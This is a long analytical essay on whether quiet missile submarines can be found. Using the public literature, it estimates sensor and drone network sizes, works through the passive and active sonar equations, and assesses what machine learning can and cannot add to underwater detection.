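| 5 km | 65 sq km | 154,000 |
| 10 km | 260 sq km | 38,500 |
| 50 km | 6,500 sq km | 1,500 |
| 100 km | 26,000 sq km | 385 |

Doubling the range of a fixed sensor quadruples the area it covers, while doubling the range of an attack submarine's sonar only doubles the area it sweeps per hour. Doubling the range also quadruples the area covered per scan by a helicopter that lowers a sonar into the water, listens, and flies on to the next spot. *Selecting the Number of Sensor Scans in Surveillance Operations* (Weinberg, 2023) simulates such a search in a square 80 units wide. The helicopter needed at least 15 scans for a 50% chance of detection when its sonar had a range of 10 units, but 15 scans gave at least a 90% chance when the range was 20 units.

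The counts in the table are minimums. They are enough only if every sensor works, and they leave most of the ocean within range of only one sensor, so no second sensor can confirm a detection. Weinberg and van der Merwe (2025), in *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance*, model a passive network that declares a submarine present as soon as any one sensor detects it. They chose this rule because short-range sensors may seldom be able to detect the same target together. But the rule also passes on every sensor's false alarms. If 38,500 sensors each test their data once a minute, and one test in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the network reports about 230 false contacts an hour. Laying the whole network twice would let sensors check each other, at twice the cost.

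An attacker could also accept gaps in coverage, because a moving submarine will eventually come within range of a sensor. Suppose 1,000 sensors with a 10-kilometre range are scattered over the same 10 million square kilometres. They cover only about 3% of the area at any moment, but a submarine moving at 5 knots would come within range of one about every 54 hours on average. These detections would be valuable intelligence and would require far fewer sensors than the honeycomb.

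A contact 54 hours old would not be enough for an attack, because the submarine could have gone 500 kilometres in any direction since then, leaving an area of about 785,000 square kilometres to search. To get a contact every six hours on average, the attacker would need about 9,000 sensors. Aircraft or other hunters would still have to search about 9,700 square kilometres after each contact. The approach would also work only if the submarine's crew had not found out where the sensors are.

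### A relay of underwater drones

Drones could follow a submarine once someone has found it. Stefanick considers a relay in which each drone trails the submarine until its energy runs low and then hands over to the next.

If energy were the only limit, following a submarine would take few drones. A study by China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated the range of Proteus, an American underwater drone, with a more advanced hydrogen-oxygen power source. At 9.3 kilometres an hour, about the speed of a submarine on patrol, it could travel 2,780 kilometres in twelve and a half days. Seven such drones, one after another, could follow a submarine through a 77-day patrol.

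Nobody knows in advance where the handovers will take place. A drone running low on power has to call a replacement without alerting the submarine. If other drones can pick up its call only within 10 kilometres, a replacement must already be within 10 kilometres of the submarine, wherever that is. Stefanick spaces the drones 10 kilometres apart over 10 million square kilometres, which gives one for every 100 square kilometres, or 100,000 in all. Doubling each drone's endurance would reduce the number of handovers but not the number of drones, because the spacing would stay the same.

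The figure is somewhat high, because drones arranged in a honeycomb could cover every point to within 10 kilometres with only 38,500. But Stefanick considers 10 kilometres optimistic for a covert call. A call over that distance would take a loud signal, which the submarine could probably hear. If the covert range is really 5 kilometres, the honeycomb needs 154,000 drones and the square grid needs 400,000.

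A better way to call for help would reduce these numbers more than any other change. If the drone following a submarine could release a small buoy that radios a satellite without the submarine's crew noticing, a replacement could come from 100 kilometres away. An attacker would then need 385 drones, so it would not always need 100,000. At 19 kilometres an hour, the highest speed in the Dalian study, the replacement would take about ten hours to catch up with a submarine moving directly away from it, and would use about a third of its energy. The drones would still have to find the submarine first and then follow it quietly, and an enemy who discovered the radio link could jam it.

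Small nuclear reactors would remove the endurance problem. But Stefanick argues that a reactor-powered drone would also need the machinery quieting of a modern submarine, which would push its size and cost towards those of a crewed attack submarine while leaving it less capable.

### Does it help if the drones are cheap?

Large numbers are less of an obstacle if each drone or sensor costs very little, but Horowitz and colleagues argue that cheap vehicles are less capable. They are usually small, with little room or power for a good sensor, so their detection range is short and the attacker must buy more of them to cover the same water. Still more are needed to replace those returning to base when their batteries or fuel cells run down. Gliders that draw energy from temperature differences in the sea can stay out for very long periods, but they are too slow and weak to keep up with a submarine.

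Underwater communication links carry little data and only work over short distances, so drones need relays on the surface or in the air to send anything far, and an enemy can interfere with those relays. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that making even part of the ocean transparent with drones would probably take an enormous number of them. They expect drone fleets to be a useful and possibly cheaper addition to traditional anti-submarine forces, but not a replacement.

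Their argument gives no figures, but the honeycomb layout lets us calculate how cheap a shorter-range sensor would have to be. A sensor with half the range covers a quarter of the area, so it saves money only if it costs less than a quarter as much to build, install and maintain. With a tenth of the range, it has to cost less than a hundredth as much. The area a moving hunter searches is proportional to its sweep width, so one with half the sweep width and the same speed saves money if it costs less than half as much.

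Mass production might meet these conditions for the sensor itself, but ships or aircraft still have to put each one in place, and the cost of that depends on distance and weather as well as on the device. If sensors last five years, for example, a network of 38,500 needs about 7,700 replacements a year, or 21 a day. A network of 154,000 needs 84 a day, many of them in deep water far from land.

Drones need even more support. A drone with a range of 2,780 kilometres cannot get home from a station more than 1,390 kilometres away, even if it turns back immediately. For a station 2,000 kilometres out, the journey takes nine days each way, and the drone needs a ship to refuel it. If 100,000 drones could each stay on station for a month, crews would have to replace about 3,300 of them every day. If each drone spent as much time in transit and repair as on station, the attacker would have to own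 200,000 to keep 100,000 on station. An effort that large would be hard to hide, and the other side could begin jamming, decoying or removing the drones long before the network was complete.

Cost alone does not rule out the smaller networks. At an assumed $100,000 per installed sensor, 38,500 sensors would cost $3.9 billion, which a major power could afford. At $1 million each, they would cost $38.5 billion, not counting replacements. Both totals assume that a sensor at that price can detect a quiet missile submarine 10 kilometres away. If the range is only 1 kilometre, the attacker needs 3.8 million sensors, which would cost about $385 billion even at $100,000 each.

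## How far away a quiet submarine can be heard

The search times in the last section depend heavily on how far away sonar can detect a missile submarine. Navies keep these distances secret, so outsiders estimate them with the passive sonar equation, which compares how loud the submarine is at the sonar with the background noise there.

### The passive sonar equation

A sonar detects a submarine when

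SL − TL − NL + AG ≥ DT

All five terms are in decibels:

- Source level (SL) is the strength of the submarine's sound one metre away.
- Transmission loss (TL) is how much the sound weakens on its way to the listener.
- Noise level (NL) is the background noise at the listener.
- Array gain (AG) is the improvement from using many microphones instead of one.
- Detection threshold (DT) is how far the signal must stand above the noise for a given chance of detection and a given false-alarm rate.

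Rearranging the equation gives the largest transmission loss at which the sonar can still detect the submarine, SL − NL + AG − DT. The example below is only illustrative, because its values come from different sources in the open literature and do not describe any real submarine.

Miasnikov's *Can Russian Strategic Submarines Survive at Sea?* (1994) models a "quiet" submarine whose source level works out to about 115 decibels at 100 hertz, a low hum. Weinberg and van der Merwe use a background noise level of 68.5 decibels around that frequency. They set the detection threshold at 10.9 decibels, which corresponds to a 50% chance of detection and one false alarm in 10,000 tests. Tyler's *The Emergence of Low-Frequency Active Acoustics as a Critical Antisubmarine Warfare Technology* (1992) takes 20 decibels as an achievable array gain. With these values, the sound can lose 115 − 68.5 + 20 −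 10.9 = 55.6 decibels on its way to the array and still meet the threshold.

The distance that corresponds to this loss depends on how the sound spreads. Near the submarine, it spreads in all directions like a growing sphere. Further out, the surface and the seabed confine it, so it spreads like a growing cylinder and weakens more slowly. Tyler's simple model switches from one to the other at one nautical mile, or 1.85 kilometres, and includes a small loss from absorption. In this model, the sonar detects the quiet submarine at about 600 metres.

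The table repeats the calculation for Miasnikov's other two model submarines. In the last column, the sonar listens 100 times as long, which lowers the threshold by 13 decibels in Weinberg and van der Merwe's formula.

| Model submarine | Source level at 100 hertz | Range, short listen | Range, 100 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 135 dB | 20 km | 300 km |
| Quiet | 115 dB | 600 m | 4 km |
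| Very quiet | 95 dB | 60 m | 270 m |

Sixty metres is less than the length of a missile submarine, so that entry effectively means the listener hears nothing until the two boats almost touch. The other entries are uncertain too. An error of 10 decibels in any term could cut the 4-kilometre range to about 900 metres or raise it to 40 kilometres. Stefanick reports Chinese estimates for slow submarines near the Miyako Strait that also vary widely, from 1 kilometre for a towed array to 63 kilometres for a long array on the seabed.

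### What six decibels buy

Six decibels is a factor of four in power. Under spherical spreading, sound spreads over four times the area when the distance doubles, so a gain of 6 decibels doubles a fixed sensor's range and quadruples the area of sea it covers. Under cylindrical spreading, the area the sound spreads over grows only in proportion to distance, so the same gain quadruples the range and the sensor covers sixteen times as much sea. Making a submarine 6 decibels quieter reduces range and coverage by the same factors.

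Sound in the real ocean doesn't follow either rule exactly, because it bends towards water in which it travels more slowly. Its speed depends on temperature, salinity and pressure. In deep water, sound from a submarine can curve down and come back up near the surface tens of kilometres away, in rings called convergence zones. Miasnikov estimates the gain there at 5 to 20 decibels. Little sound reaches the shadow zones between the rings, so a listener may hear a submarine at 60 kilometres and miss it at 30. A submarine's crew can measure the surrounding water and choose a depth where sonar works badly.

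### How quieting shrank the ranges

For about three decades after the Second World War, Soviet submarines were much louder than American ones. Tyler cites estimates of a 20 to 40 decibel gap, which gave American tactical sonars up to 100 times the detection range of Soviet ones. By the same estimates, Soviet source levels fell by 30 decibels between 1975 and 1988. That reduces the detection range by a factor of about 30 under spherical spreading and 1,000 under cylindrical spreading. A seabed array that could detect the older boats at 1,000 kilometres would have detected the newer ones at about 30 kilometres at best.

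Much of the improvement came from precise manufacturing. According to specialists cited in Miasnikov's *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces*, tightening the tolerance on the teeth of the main turbine gears by a fraction of a millimetre made Russian submarines 30 to 40 decibels quieter. Russian missile submarines still had two hulls, two reactors and two propeller shafts, which made them reliable but harder to silence.

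In *Climate Change and Military Power*, Gilli, Gilli, Ricchi and colleagues (2024) collect open-source submarine noise levels, which they warn may be inaccurate. Soviet nuclear submarines of the 1970s radiated 150 to 170 decibels. By the 2010s, Russian boats radiated about 110 and American ones about 95, while Chinese boats are still at 110 to 120. If these numbers are right, a sonar could hear a Chinese boat 6 to 18 times as far away as an American one if the sound spreads spherically, and the ratio would be larger if it spreads cylindrically.

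Further quieting will probably matter less. Gilli and colleagues note that builders have already taken most of the large opportunities to reduce noise. Once a boat is audible only within 270 metres, removing another 6 decibels shortens that range by just 135 metres.

The 2009 collision between HMS *Vanguard* and *Le Triomphant* is consistent with the bottom row of the table, since each crew might have heard nothing until it was too late to turn. A Russian Sierra-class attack submarine also hit USS *Baton Rouge* off Murmansk in 1992. A submarine that can hear its target only within 270 metres has to stay less than two boat lengths away to follow it, and Miasnikov warns that covert trailing may end in a collision.

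Miasnikov concluded in 1994 that American attack submarines could not plausibly trail Russian missile submarines day after day in the Barents Sea, the Sea of Okhotsk or near the Arctic ice edge, provided that Russia used advanced silencing and maintained and operated the boats properly. A worn bearing or a careless crew can bring back noise that took years to remove.

### Why longer arrays and longer listening stop paying

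A submarine's sound reaches an array's microphones in a predictable order, so a computer can line up the recordings and add them together. The signal then grows faster than the noise, and each doubling of the number of microphones raises the signal-to-noise ratio by about 3 decibels.

This requires the sound wave to keep its shape along the whole array, which is called coherence. Moving water and reflections from the surface and seabed gradually distort the wave. Beyond a certain length the recordings no longer line up, and extra microphones add almost nothing. Tyler's figure of 20 decibels comes from theoretical models and 17 sets of measurements of how far coherence extends at low frequencies. Even that much gain requires an array about 76 metres long at 1,000 hertz and 7.6 kilometres long at 10 hertz. The arrays have to be longest at low frequencies, where submarine noise is hardest to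 suppress.

Listening longer has a similar limit. For a weak signal, listening ten times as long lowers the threshold by only about 5 decibels. If the shorter listening time in the table is one second, the longer one is 100 seconds, and lowering the threshold by another 10 decibels would take nearly three hours. A boat moving at 5 knots covers 26 kilometres in that time.

Steady machinery tones make a submarine somewhat easier to detect. Miasnikov estimates that they can be as narrow as 0.1 to 1 hertz, so a computer can analyze only that narrow band and ignore the noise outside it. Using a band narrower than the tone doesn't help, though, and the tone broadens when the submarine changes speed or its machinery runs unevenly. Algorithms can partly correct for distortion, but Stefanick doubts that this will offset the quieting of submarines.

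### A warmer ocean

Most forecasts of transparent oceans assume that the water will stay the same. Gilli and colleagues tested that assumption by simulating how sound would travel in 1970–1999 and, under a worst-case emissions scenario, in 2070–2099. They took temperature and salinity from a climate model, averaged them over each 30-year period, calculated the speed of sound at each depth, and fed the results into the acoustic model BELLHOP.

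The study covered six deep-water areas, three in the North Atlantic and three in the western Pacific. For passive sonar, it assumed a tolerable loss of 80 decibels, which favors the listener more than the example above does. The table gives some of the resulting maximum ranges.

| Area | Submarine's depth | 1970–1999 | 2070–2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the Bay of Biscay | 100 m | about 10 km | almost 100 km |
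| Beyond the Bay of Biscay | 200 m | 60 km | under 20 km |
| Beyond the Bay of Biscay | 300 m | 35 km | under 20 km |
| Greenland Sea | 300 m | 60 km | just over 20 km |
| Sea of Japan, sonar also near 100 m | 100 m | 10 km | about 45 km |

In the Philippine Sea, ranges fell by 20 to 30% at all depths, for example from 10 kilometres to 7. Ranges near Tenerife and in the South China Sea did not change significantly.

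The effect reverses for shallow submarines in two of the areas. Beyond the Bay of Biscay, a submarine at 100 metres could be heard about ten times further away than before, while one at 200 metres would become much harder to hear. A missile submarine could usually stay deep, but it would be more exposed when it came up to communicate. North Korea's older submarines would be harder to hide in the Sea of Japan, because they are noisy and cannot dive as deep.

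Active sonar also lost range in most cases. In the Greenland Sea, its direct range against submarines at depths of 100 or 200 metres fell by up to half. In the Sea of Japan, its range through convergence zones fell by as much as 90% in some cases. When the sea warms from above, sound bends further downwards, which especially reduces the range of sonars mounted on ships' hulls.

The study holds everything except transmission loss constant, including submarine noise, background noise and sonar technology. It gives no ranges for the decades between the two periods, so it provides little evidence about the 2030s or 2040s. The largest reductions it projects in passive sonar range are roughly threefold, much smaller than those from 13 years of Soviet quieting. Still, its results are a reason to doubt that submarines will become steadily easier to hear, especially in Atlantic waters that matter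 to Britain and France.

### Active sonar and its price

Active sonar gets around quieting by supplying its own sound, but that sound has to travel to the submarine and back. The equation therefore subtracts the transmission loss twice and adds target strength, a measure of how well the hull reflects sound. Under spherical spreading in both directions, doubling the range takes 12 decibels, or 16 times the power. Under cylindrical spreading it takes 6 decibels, plus whatever the water absorbs.

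Seawater absorbs high frequencies much faster than low ones. Tyler calculates that the best frequency is in the thousands of hertz for ranges of one to three nautical miles and drops to hundreds of hertz for long ranges. According to the Chinese literature that Stefanick cites, a 10,000-hertz active sonar in the Yellow Sea has a range of about 3.5 to 5 kilometres, depending on the season and the sonar's depth.

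Low-frequency sonar could reach much further, but the equipment is very large. Tyler describes an experimental American system that weighed about 45 tonnes and needed a megawatt of power. Every extra 3 decibels would double both the weight and the power. Its test ship, the *Cory Chouest*, lowered the sound sources through a well in the hull and towed more than a mile of receivers.

More power also stops helping once echoes from the surface, the seabed and schools of fish drown out the submarine's echo, because a louder pulse strengthens all the echoes. Tyler's curves extend to hundreds of kilometres, but they show the source level a sonar would need if background noise were the only obstacle, not detections of real submarines. The sea trials he describes up to 1992 mainly measured unwanted echoes.

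The US Navy eventually put low-frequency active sonar on its SURTASS surveillance ships, which tow long passive arrays, according to the Naval Submarine League. The public record contains no reliable figure for how far away this sonar can detect a quiet missile submarine. The range matters because a sonar that could detect missile submarines at 100 kilometres in every direction would shrink the network of 38,500 fixed sensors described earlier to 385.

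As with any active sonar, the submarine would usually hear the pulse before the sonar detected the submarine. Suppose a sonar sends out a pulse at 220 decibels and can tolerate a loss of 80 decibels each way. At the limit of the sonar's range, the pulse reaches the submarine at 140 decibels, far above the background in the worked example. A loud ship also reveals its position to anyone else listening. That may be acceptable in peacetime, but in a war the ship would need protection from submarines and missiles for as long as it searched.

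### Spreading out the senders and receivers

A submarine that turns away can weaken its echo as well as increase the distance. Tyler models a submarine as a cylinder about 90 metres long and 9 metres wide. By his formula, a 200-hertz echo is thousands of times weaker when the cylinder is turned 40 degrees from broadside. The difference is smaller for a real hull, which has fins and internal structures, but it is still significant.

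Multistatic sonar makes this manoeuvre less reliable. A hull that reflects little sound back to the sender may reflect more towards a receiver elsewhere. Each pulse still reveals the sender, but the submarine's crew does not know where the silent receivers are. Aviation Week reports that the American P-8A patrol aircraft was designed to drop buoys for multistatic sonar in large, complex patterns, to defeat evasive tactics that worked against earlier active buoys.

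Open sources give no dependable range at which these fields can detect a modern missile submarine. The range would vary with buoy spacing, water conditions and the submarine's angle, so a single figure would mean little. An aircraft can use the buoys to search a suspected area, but its crew has to know roughly where to drop them, and they stop working when their batteries run out.

In 2025, European Security & Defence described anti-submarine warfare as shifting partly from a few passive systems to many active sensors, and suggested that even frigates might have reason to become noisier. Stefanick expects multistatic fields, perhaps combined with magnetic sensors, to be among the most cost-effective ways to detect submarines over the next 20 years. But he expects them to work best in bastions, where the defender can freely use active sonar to find intruding attack submarines. Russia is reportedly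 already installing a seabed system called Harmony, which combines active and passive sensors.

### Listening with fibre-optic cables

Distributed acoustic sensing turns a fibre-optic cable into a long line of microphones. A device on shore sends laser pulses down the fibre, and tiny flaws in the glass scatter some of the light back. Passing sound slightly stretches and squeezes the fibre, which changes the returning light. The time the light takes to return shows where along the cable the change happened. A 100-kilometre cable with a sensing point every 10 metres has 10,000 sensing points.

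The method already works at sea. In 2020, researchers in Norway recorded baleen whales along 120 kilometres of telecommunications cable off Svalbard, and others have recorded ships and earthquakes. These are much easier to detect than a missile submarine. The low calls of fin whales reach about 190 decibels, while Miasnikov's quiet submarine produces 120 decibels at a similar frequency, which makes the whale's call about ten million times as powerful. Published demonstrations mostly involve such loud sources, and they do not show how far away the method can detect a quiet submarine.

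A cable puts no sound into the water, so a submarine's crew cannot hear that anyone is listening. But the routes of most commercial cables are public, so a crew can avoid the cables or an enemy can cut them. Standard equipment also reaches only about 100 kilometres or somewhat more from shore, because the amplifiers in long-distance cables usually block the returning light.

Even if a cable could detect a missile submarine up to a kilometre away on either side, 100 kilometres of it would cover only 200 square kilometres. That could be useful across a strait or outside a naval base. Covering ten million square kilometres of open ocean would take 50,000 cables of that length, nearly all of them far beyond the reach of a laser on shore.

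## What machine learning can add to sonar

Analysts disagree about why quiet submarines are hard to find. Some think sensors have long picked up traces of them, but computers were too slow to separate those traces from everything else in the sea. If they are right, AI would remove the main obstacle. Others think the signal reaching the sensor is often too faint for any algorithm to recover, so only better or closer sensors would help.

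Bryan Clark's *The Emerging Era in Undersea Warfare*, a 2015 study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), is an early statement of the first view. Clark argues that scientists had understood most alternative ways of detecting submarines for decades, but processors had been too slow to run the detailed ocean models these methods need. With such a model, a computer could predict the normal state of the sea and look for the small change a submarine makes. Clark has since argued that advances in signal processing and acoustic modelling are helping China and Russia hunt American submarines.

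This argument is more about active sonar, background noise and wakes than about hearing a submarine's machinery. According to CSBA, Clark expected passive sonar to keep losing effectiveness as submarines became quieter. Stefanick, who holds the second view, attributes passive sonar's limits to the trade-off between missed submarines and false alarms, and to constant changes in noise and in how sound travels. The two therefore disagree less about passive sonar than about the other methods.

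One of Clark's examples shows how small the traces can be. A submarine's hull blocks some of the sea's natural noise and reflects some of it, so a computer model that predicted this noise might detect the difference. If the noise arrived evenly from all directions, a missile submarine lying broadside one kilometre away would block less than 0.02% of it, changing the level at a single microphone by less than a thousandth of a decibel. A large array that measures noise from one narrow direction at a time would register a bigger change, but the model would still have to predict the noise in each direction very accurately.

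### The best that any detector can do

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved a limit on how well any detector can perform, including one that uses AI. The best detector calculates how much more probable a recording would be with a submarine present than without one, and raises the alarm when this ratio passes a threshold. No other detector with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer submarines. Calculating the ratio requires exact knowledge of how the submarine and the sea sound. A neural network can approximate the ratio from examples, but it can't outperform a detector that uses the exact one.

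How close existing sonar comes to the limit depends on what its designers know about the signal. The first part of *From Signals to Evidence* (2026), a study of AI in sonar, describes two traditional kinds of detector. An energy detector checks only whether there is more sound than usual, while a matched filter compares the recording with a template of the expected signal.

Suppose a sonar monitors a 100-hertz band for 100 seconds, in steady noise of known strength. The table shows the signal-to-noise ratio across the band at which the sonar would detect a submarine half the time, with one false alarm in 10,000 tests.

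| What the detector knows about the signal | Signal-to-noise ratio needed |
|---|---|
| Only that it adds power | −14 dB |
| It is a tone 0.1 hertz wide, at an unknown frequency | −26 dB |
| Its exact waveform | −32 dB |

Sonar operators have searched for narrow tones for decades, so the 12 decibels between the first two rows are not a gain from AI. An algorithm could gain at most part of the remaining 6 decibels, because nobody can predict the exact waveform of a foreign submarine's machinery. If the submarine makes only a random hiss without tones, AI can't improve detection, because the energy detector is already the best possible.

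Even the full 6 decibels would help much more against some submarines than others. In the earlier range calculation, they would raise the detection range for the "quiet" model submarine from 4 kilometres to about 16. For the "very quiet" one, the range would rise from 270 metres to 540, and a network would still need about 13 million sensors to detect it anywhere in an area of ten million square kilometres.

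Machine learning can help somewhat more when the submarine's sound has a pattern. If the same power is spread evenly over ten tones, a detector that uses their spacing to add them together needs about 4 decibels less signal than one that checks each frequency separately. A neural network could learn the spacing from recordings, though engineers who already knew it could program it in.

All these figures assume that the sonar knows the strength of the background noise. Clark's argument is strongest on this point. If the sonar's prediction of the noise can be off by 1 decibel, or about 26%, an energy detector can't distinguish a submarine that adds less than that from an error in the prediction, however long it listens. To reach the −14 decibels in the first row, the sonar would have to know the background to within about 0.16 decibels. A learned model of wind, shipping and marine life could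 bring existing sonar closer to its limit, especially against submarines without clear tones.

### Sorting contacts and combining sensors

The most obvious use for AI is after detection, when operators have to decide which contacts are whales, fishing boats or rocks. At 20 minutes each, the 240 false contacts a day in the earlier example take 80 hours to check. A classifier that correctly dismissed 90% of them would cut that to eight hours, about one operator's shift.

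A good classifier also lets a navy lower its detection threshold, because the computer can remove the additional false alarms. If a classifier removed 99% of false alarms and kept every real submarine, the detector could raise 100 times as many alarms without giving the operators more work. For the energy detector in the table, this would lower the required signal-to-noise ratio by only 2 decibels, enough to extend a range limited by spherical spreading by about a quarter. The benefit is larger where false contacts come mainly from ships and animals, since raising the threshold does little to remove false alarms from a loud whale.

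Computers can also combine evidence from many sensors. Breaking Defense (2024) described anti-submarine warfare as a contest in which AI already combines acoustic evidence from scores of scattered sensors. If ten sensors receive a submarine's sound equally well and their noise is independent, together they can detect a signal about 5 decibels weaker than one could alone. In the open ocean, though, a quiet submarine will seldom be within range of ten sensors, and if only one picks it up, adding the other nine recordings makes detection harder because they contain only noise.

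AI can help active sonar too. Low-frequency sonar gives a less precise position than the medium-frequency kind on most ships. Clark expects better modelling and processing to sharpen its results enough to make it useful for hunting individual submarines. Active sonar also has more to gain from templates than passive sonar, because its operators know exactly what sound they sent out.

In *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection*, Zhang, Zhang and Yang (2025) trained neural networks to estimate a target's direction and distance separately, then combined the two estimates into a position. The method performed well in difficult conditions. There were too few underwater recordings to train the networks properly, so the researchers used simulated data and transfer learning, which adapts a network already trained on something else.

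### What the experiments show

The second part of the study is closer to the problem of detecting a faint submarine. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected an array of underwater microphones to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Ordinary audio models are poorly suited to this task because their developers train them mainly on prominent sounds that people can hear. The models also discard the small timing differences between microphones that reveal a sound's direction.

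Li and colleagues therefore process the sound before the language model receives it. One part of the system estimates the sound's direction by combining the microphone signals to favour one bearing and suppress noise from others. Two other parts use this direction to look for a target and for narrow tones. The language model then compares whether the sound is better explained by a target or by noise alone, and reports the bearing, the frequencies of any tones, the estimated range and its confidence in each.

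The reasoning behind this design fits the calculation with ten tones. A single peak is weak evidence of a target, because noise produces peaks too. A real target should produce tones that last, change together and come from the same direction. In the experiments, the system detected targets reliably and estimated their bearings accurately, both in pure random noise and in a mixture of ocean sounds.

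Li and colleagues trained the system on data from a simulator that models how sound travels through realistic seas. The simulator can produce as many examples as they want, each with a known answer, but its targets make the kinds of sounds that its designers expected. The results are good evidence that a language model can use sonar data and explain its conclusions, but much weaker evidence that it could find a foreign missile submarine that has never appeared in its training data.

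A classifier's test score can greatly overstate how well it identifies ships that were not in its training recordings. Researchers usually train a classifier on some recordings and test it on others. If they divide the recordings at random, clips of the same ship can end up in both groups, and the classifier may recognize the ship instead of learning what its type sounds like. *UniqueShip* (2026) measured this effect in two widely used collections of recordings of real ships. Random division raised accuracy by 10 to 48 percentage points compared with a more careful division. A classifier that scores 90% on a randomly divided test might therefore score between 42% and 80% on new ships.

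The same ship also sounds different at another distance, partly because echoes from the surface and seabed arrive at different times. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) notes that accuracy still drops by double digits when classifiers face a new distance or a different seabed. These drops occur with surface ships, which should be easier to classify because they are much louder than a missile submarine on patrol.

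Larger models trained on many kinds of sound might cope better. Developers of such "foundation models" for animal calls say that they generalize well, but *Do bioacoustic foundation models hear through the noise?* (2026) is presented as the first known test of that claim on continuous underwater recordings. Its experiments sort the recordings by signal-to-noise ratio, so the results show how performance changes as the sound gets fainter. Anyone claiming that AI can detect missile submarines would need to publish the same kind of results.

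### Too few submarines to learn from

*UniqueShip* introduces a collection of 2,460 hours of sound from 4,218 ships, an average of about 35 minutes per ship. The world has only 44 missile submarines, and their owners try to prevent anyone from recording them. A foreign navy has its best chance to record one when it leaves port, but the submarine may then be on the surface or moving faster than it does on patrol. The navy most needs recordings of a deep, slow submarine, but it has to find one before it can record it.

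CIMSEC's *A Roadmap to Successful Sonar AI* gives another reason for slow progress. Almost nobody except navies uses passive sonar, so companies have had little incentive to invest in machine learning for it. Within the US military, sonar AI also attracts less investment than radar AI, which many commands want.

The shortage of recordings affects testing as well as training. To be 95% confident that a detector finds at least 90% of submarines, a navy would have to test it on 29 independent encounters without a miss. It would need separate tests for each class of submarine and for different waters. According to the Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, object that a Chinese scheme said to reduce submarines' chance of survival to 5% would need many connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on the sounds of its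 targets.

A navy could do without recordings of its targets by training a computer only on the normal sounds of the sea, which are easy to record, and having it report anything unusual. But the computer could also report a rare whale call or a ship with a damaged propeller, and it could miss a quiet submarine, whose sound may barely differ from the background. Navies can also record their own submarines, but those recordings are more useful for learning how to hide than for learning what a rival's submarines sound like.

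### Why Sanchez calls the gain evolutionary

Sanchez's 2026 study assessed five groups of technology and found a benefit only from AI applied to passive sonar. The groups were quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space, advanced acoustic sensors, and lidar, which uses laser light as sonar uses sound. In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sanchez explained how most of them fail. Sanchez made order-of-magnitude estimates, which are rough but sufficient when a technology falls short by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

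AI addresses a real weakness in sonar and already works to some extent, but Sanchez judges that the abilities shown in the unclassified literature point to evolutionary rather than revolutionary progress. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors, by contrast, don't address what currently limits detection. A more sensitive microphone, for instance, picks up the background noise more clearly along with the submarine. Space-based sensors and lidar would need advances far beyond anything Sanchez considers plausible in the foreseeable future.

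That judgement fits the arithmetic above, where each better algorithm gains a few decibels. Soviet builders made their submarines 30 decibels quieter in 13 years, according to the estimates cited earlier. AI would have to offset a reduction of that size to restore the detection ranges of the 1970s, and the signal-to-noise ratios in the table rule that out.

No algorithm, secret or published, can get past the limit for the data it receives. Navies don't publish their best results, and their secret systems may well use better recordings, larger arrays and better models of the sea, and so come closer to the limit than any published system. But if a navy has made a revolutionary advance in passive sonar, it has probably also found a way to place its sensors much closer to submarines or to build much better arrays.

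AI might also speed up research into sensors. In a paper on international security, OpenAI describes a thought experiment in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. If that pace lasted until 2040, a decade would bring a century of progress at today's rate. OpenAI uses the scenario to introduce a wider discussion of how AI could upset deterrence, not as a forecast. Still, the possibility of such rapid progress weakens any conclusion drawn from today's sensors, including Sanchez's. However, faster research could also produce quieter submarines, and both sides would still have to test their inventions at sea.

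### Kill webs under water

On land and in the air, armed forces increasingly want to link sensors and weapons in a "kill web", so that any sensor can guide any weapon. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), a September report by Bruce Jones and David Victor, argues that although the AI revolution is real, physics keeps the seas far from transparent for now. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Jones and Victor conclude that physics sharply limits kill webs under water, and that stealth rather than connectivity will decide who has the advantage there.

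Jones told O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, that the main obstacle is the short range and low capacity of underwater communication. Crossing the Atlantic or Pacific also uses much of a drone's space, energy and computing power.

An underwater drone can record far more data than it can send by sound. An array of 100 microphones, each taking 2,000 measurements a second at 16 bits, produces 3.2 million bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, an assumed but reasonable rate for a long underwater link, a drone would need about 53 minutes to transmit one second of recordings. A drone with its own AI could instead analyze the recordings on board and send a 1,000-bit report in one second.

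Analysing sound on board may be one of the most useful things AI can do under water, because it lets drones work with very little communication. But each drone discards most of its data. If five drones each receive a sound too weak to report, nobody can combine their recordings afterwards, and track-before-detect depends on combining them. Sound also takes about 67 seconds to travel 100 kilometres under water.

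Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told O'Connor that growing drone fleets will make the seabed more transparent over time. That transparency would be local, which is compatible with Jones and Victor's argument. Drones around ports and straits are closer to each other and to shore, and a cable can carry their data.

### The submarine has computers too

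A missile submarine has more room and power for AI than a small drone, and its crew can use it to listen for hunters. Stefanick expects China and Russia to improve their sensors and processing at roughly the same pace as the United States and its allies. Because sensors are easier to install near home, a country could probably use new methods to protect its own missile submarines in nearby waters before it could use them to threaten a rival's far away. This helps the bastion fleets of Russia and China most, while American boats have to rely more on their own sensors.

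A navy also has plenty of recordings of its own submarines. Its engineers can train a detector like the enemy's, run it on one of their own boats and find out which tones give the boat away. They can then fix the machinery or have the crew run a different pump. Each change may make a rival's existing recordings less useful.

Despite the warnings in his 2015 study, Clark expects the technologies that help hunters to help submarines as well. A submarine could play sounds that cancel its own noise, as noise-cancelling headphones do, or jam an active sonar. Both require fast processing and a good model of the sea. To weaken a 100-hertz tone by 20 decibels, the cancelling sound must match its strength and arrive within about 0.16 milliseconds of the right moment. Both conditions must hold in every direction where someone might be listening, which is difficult for a hull up to 170 metres long.

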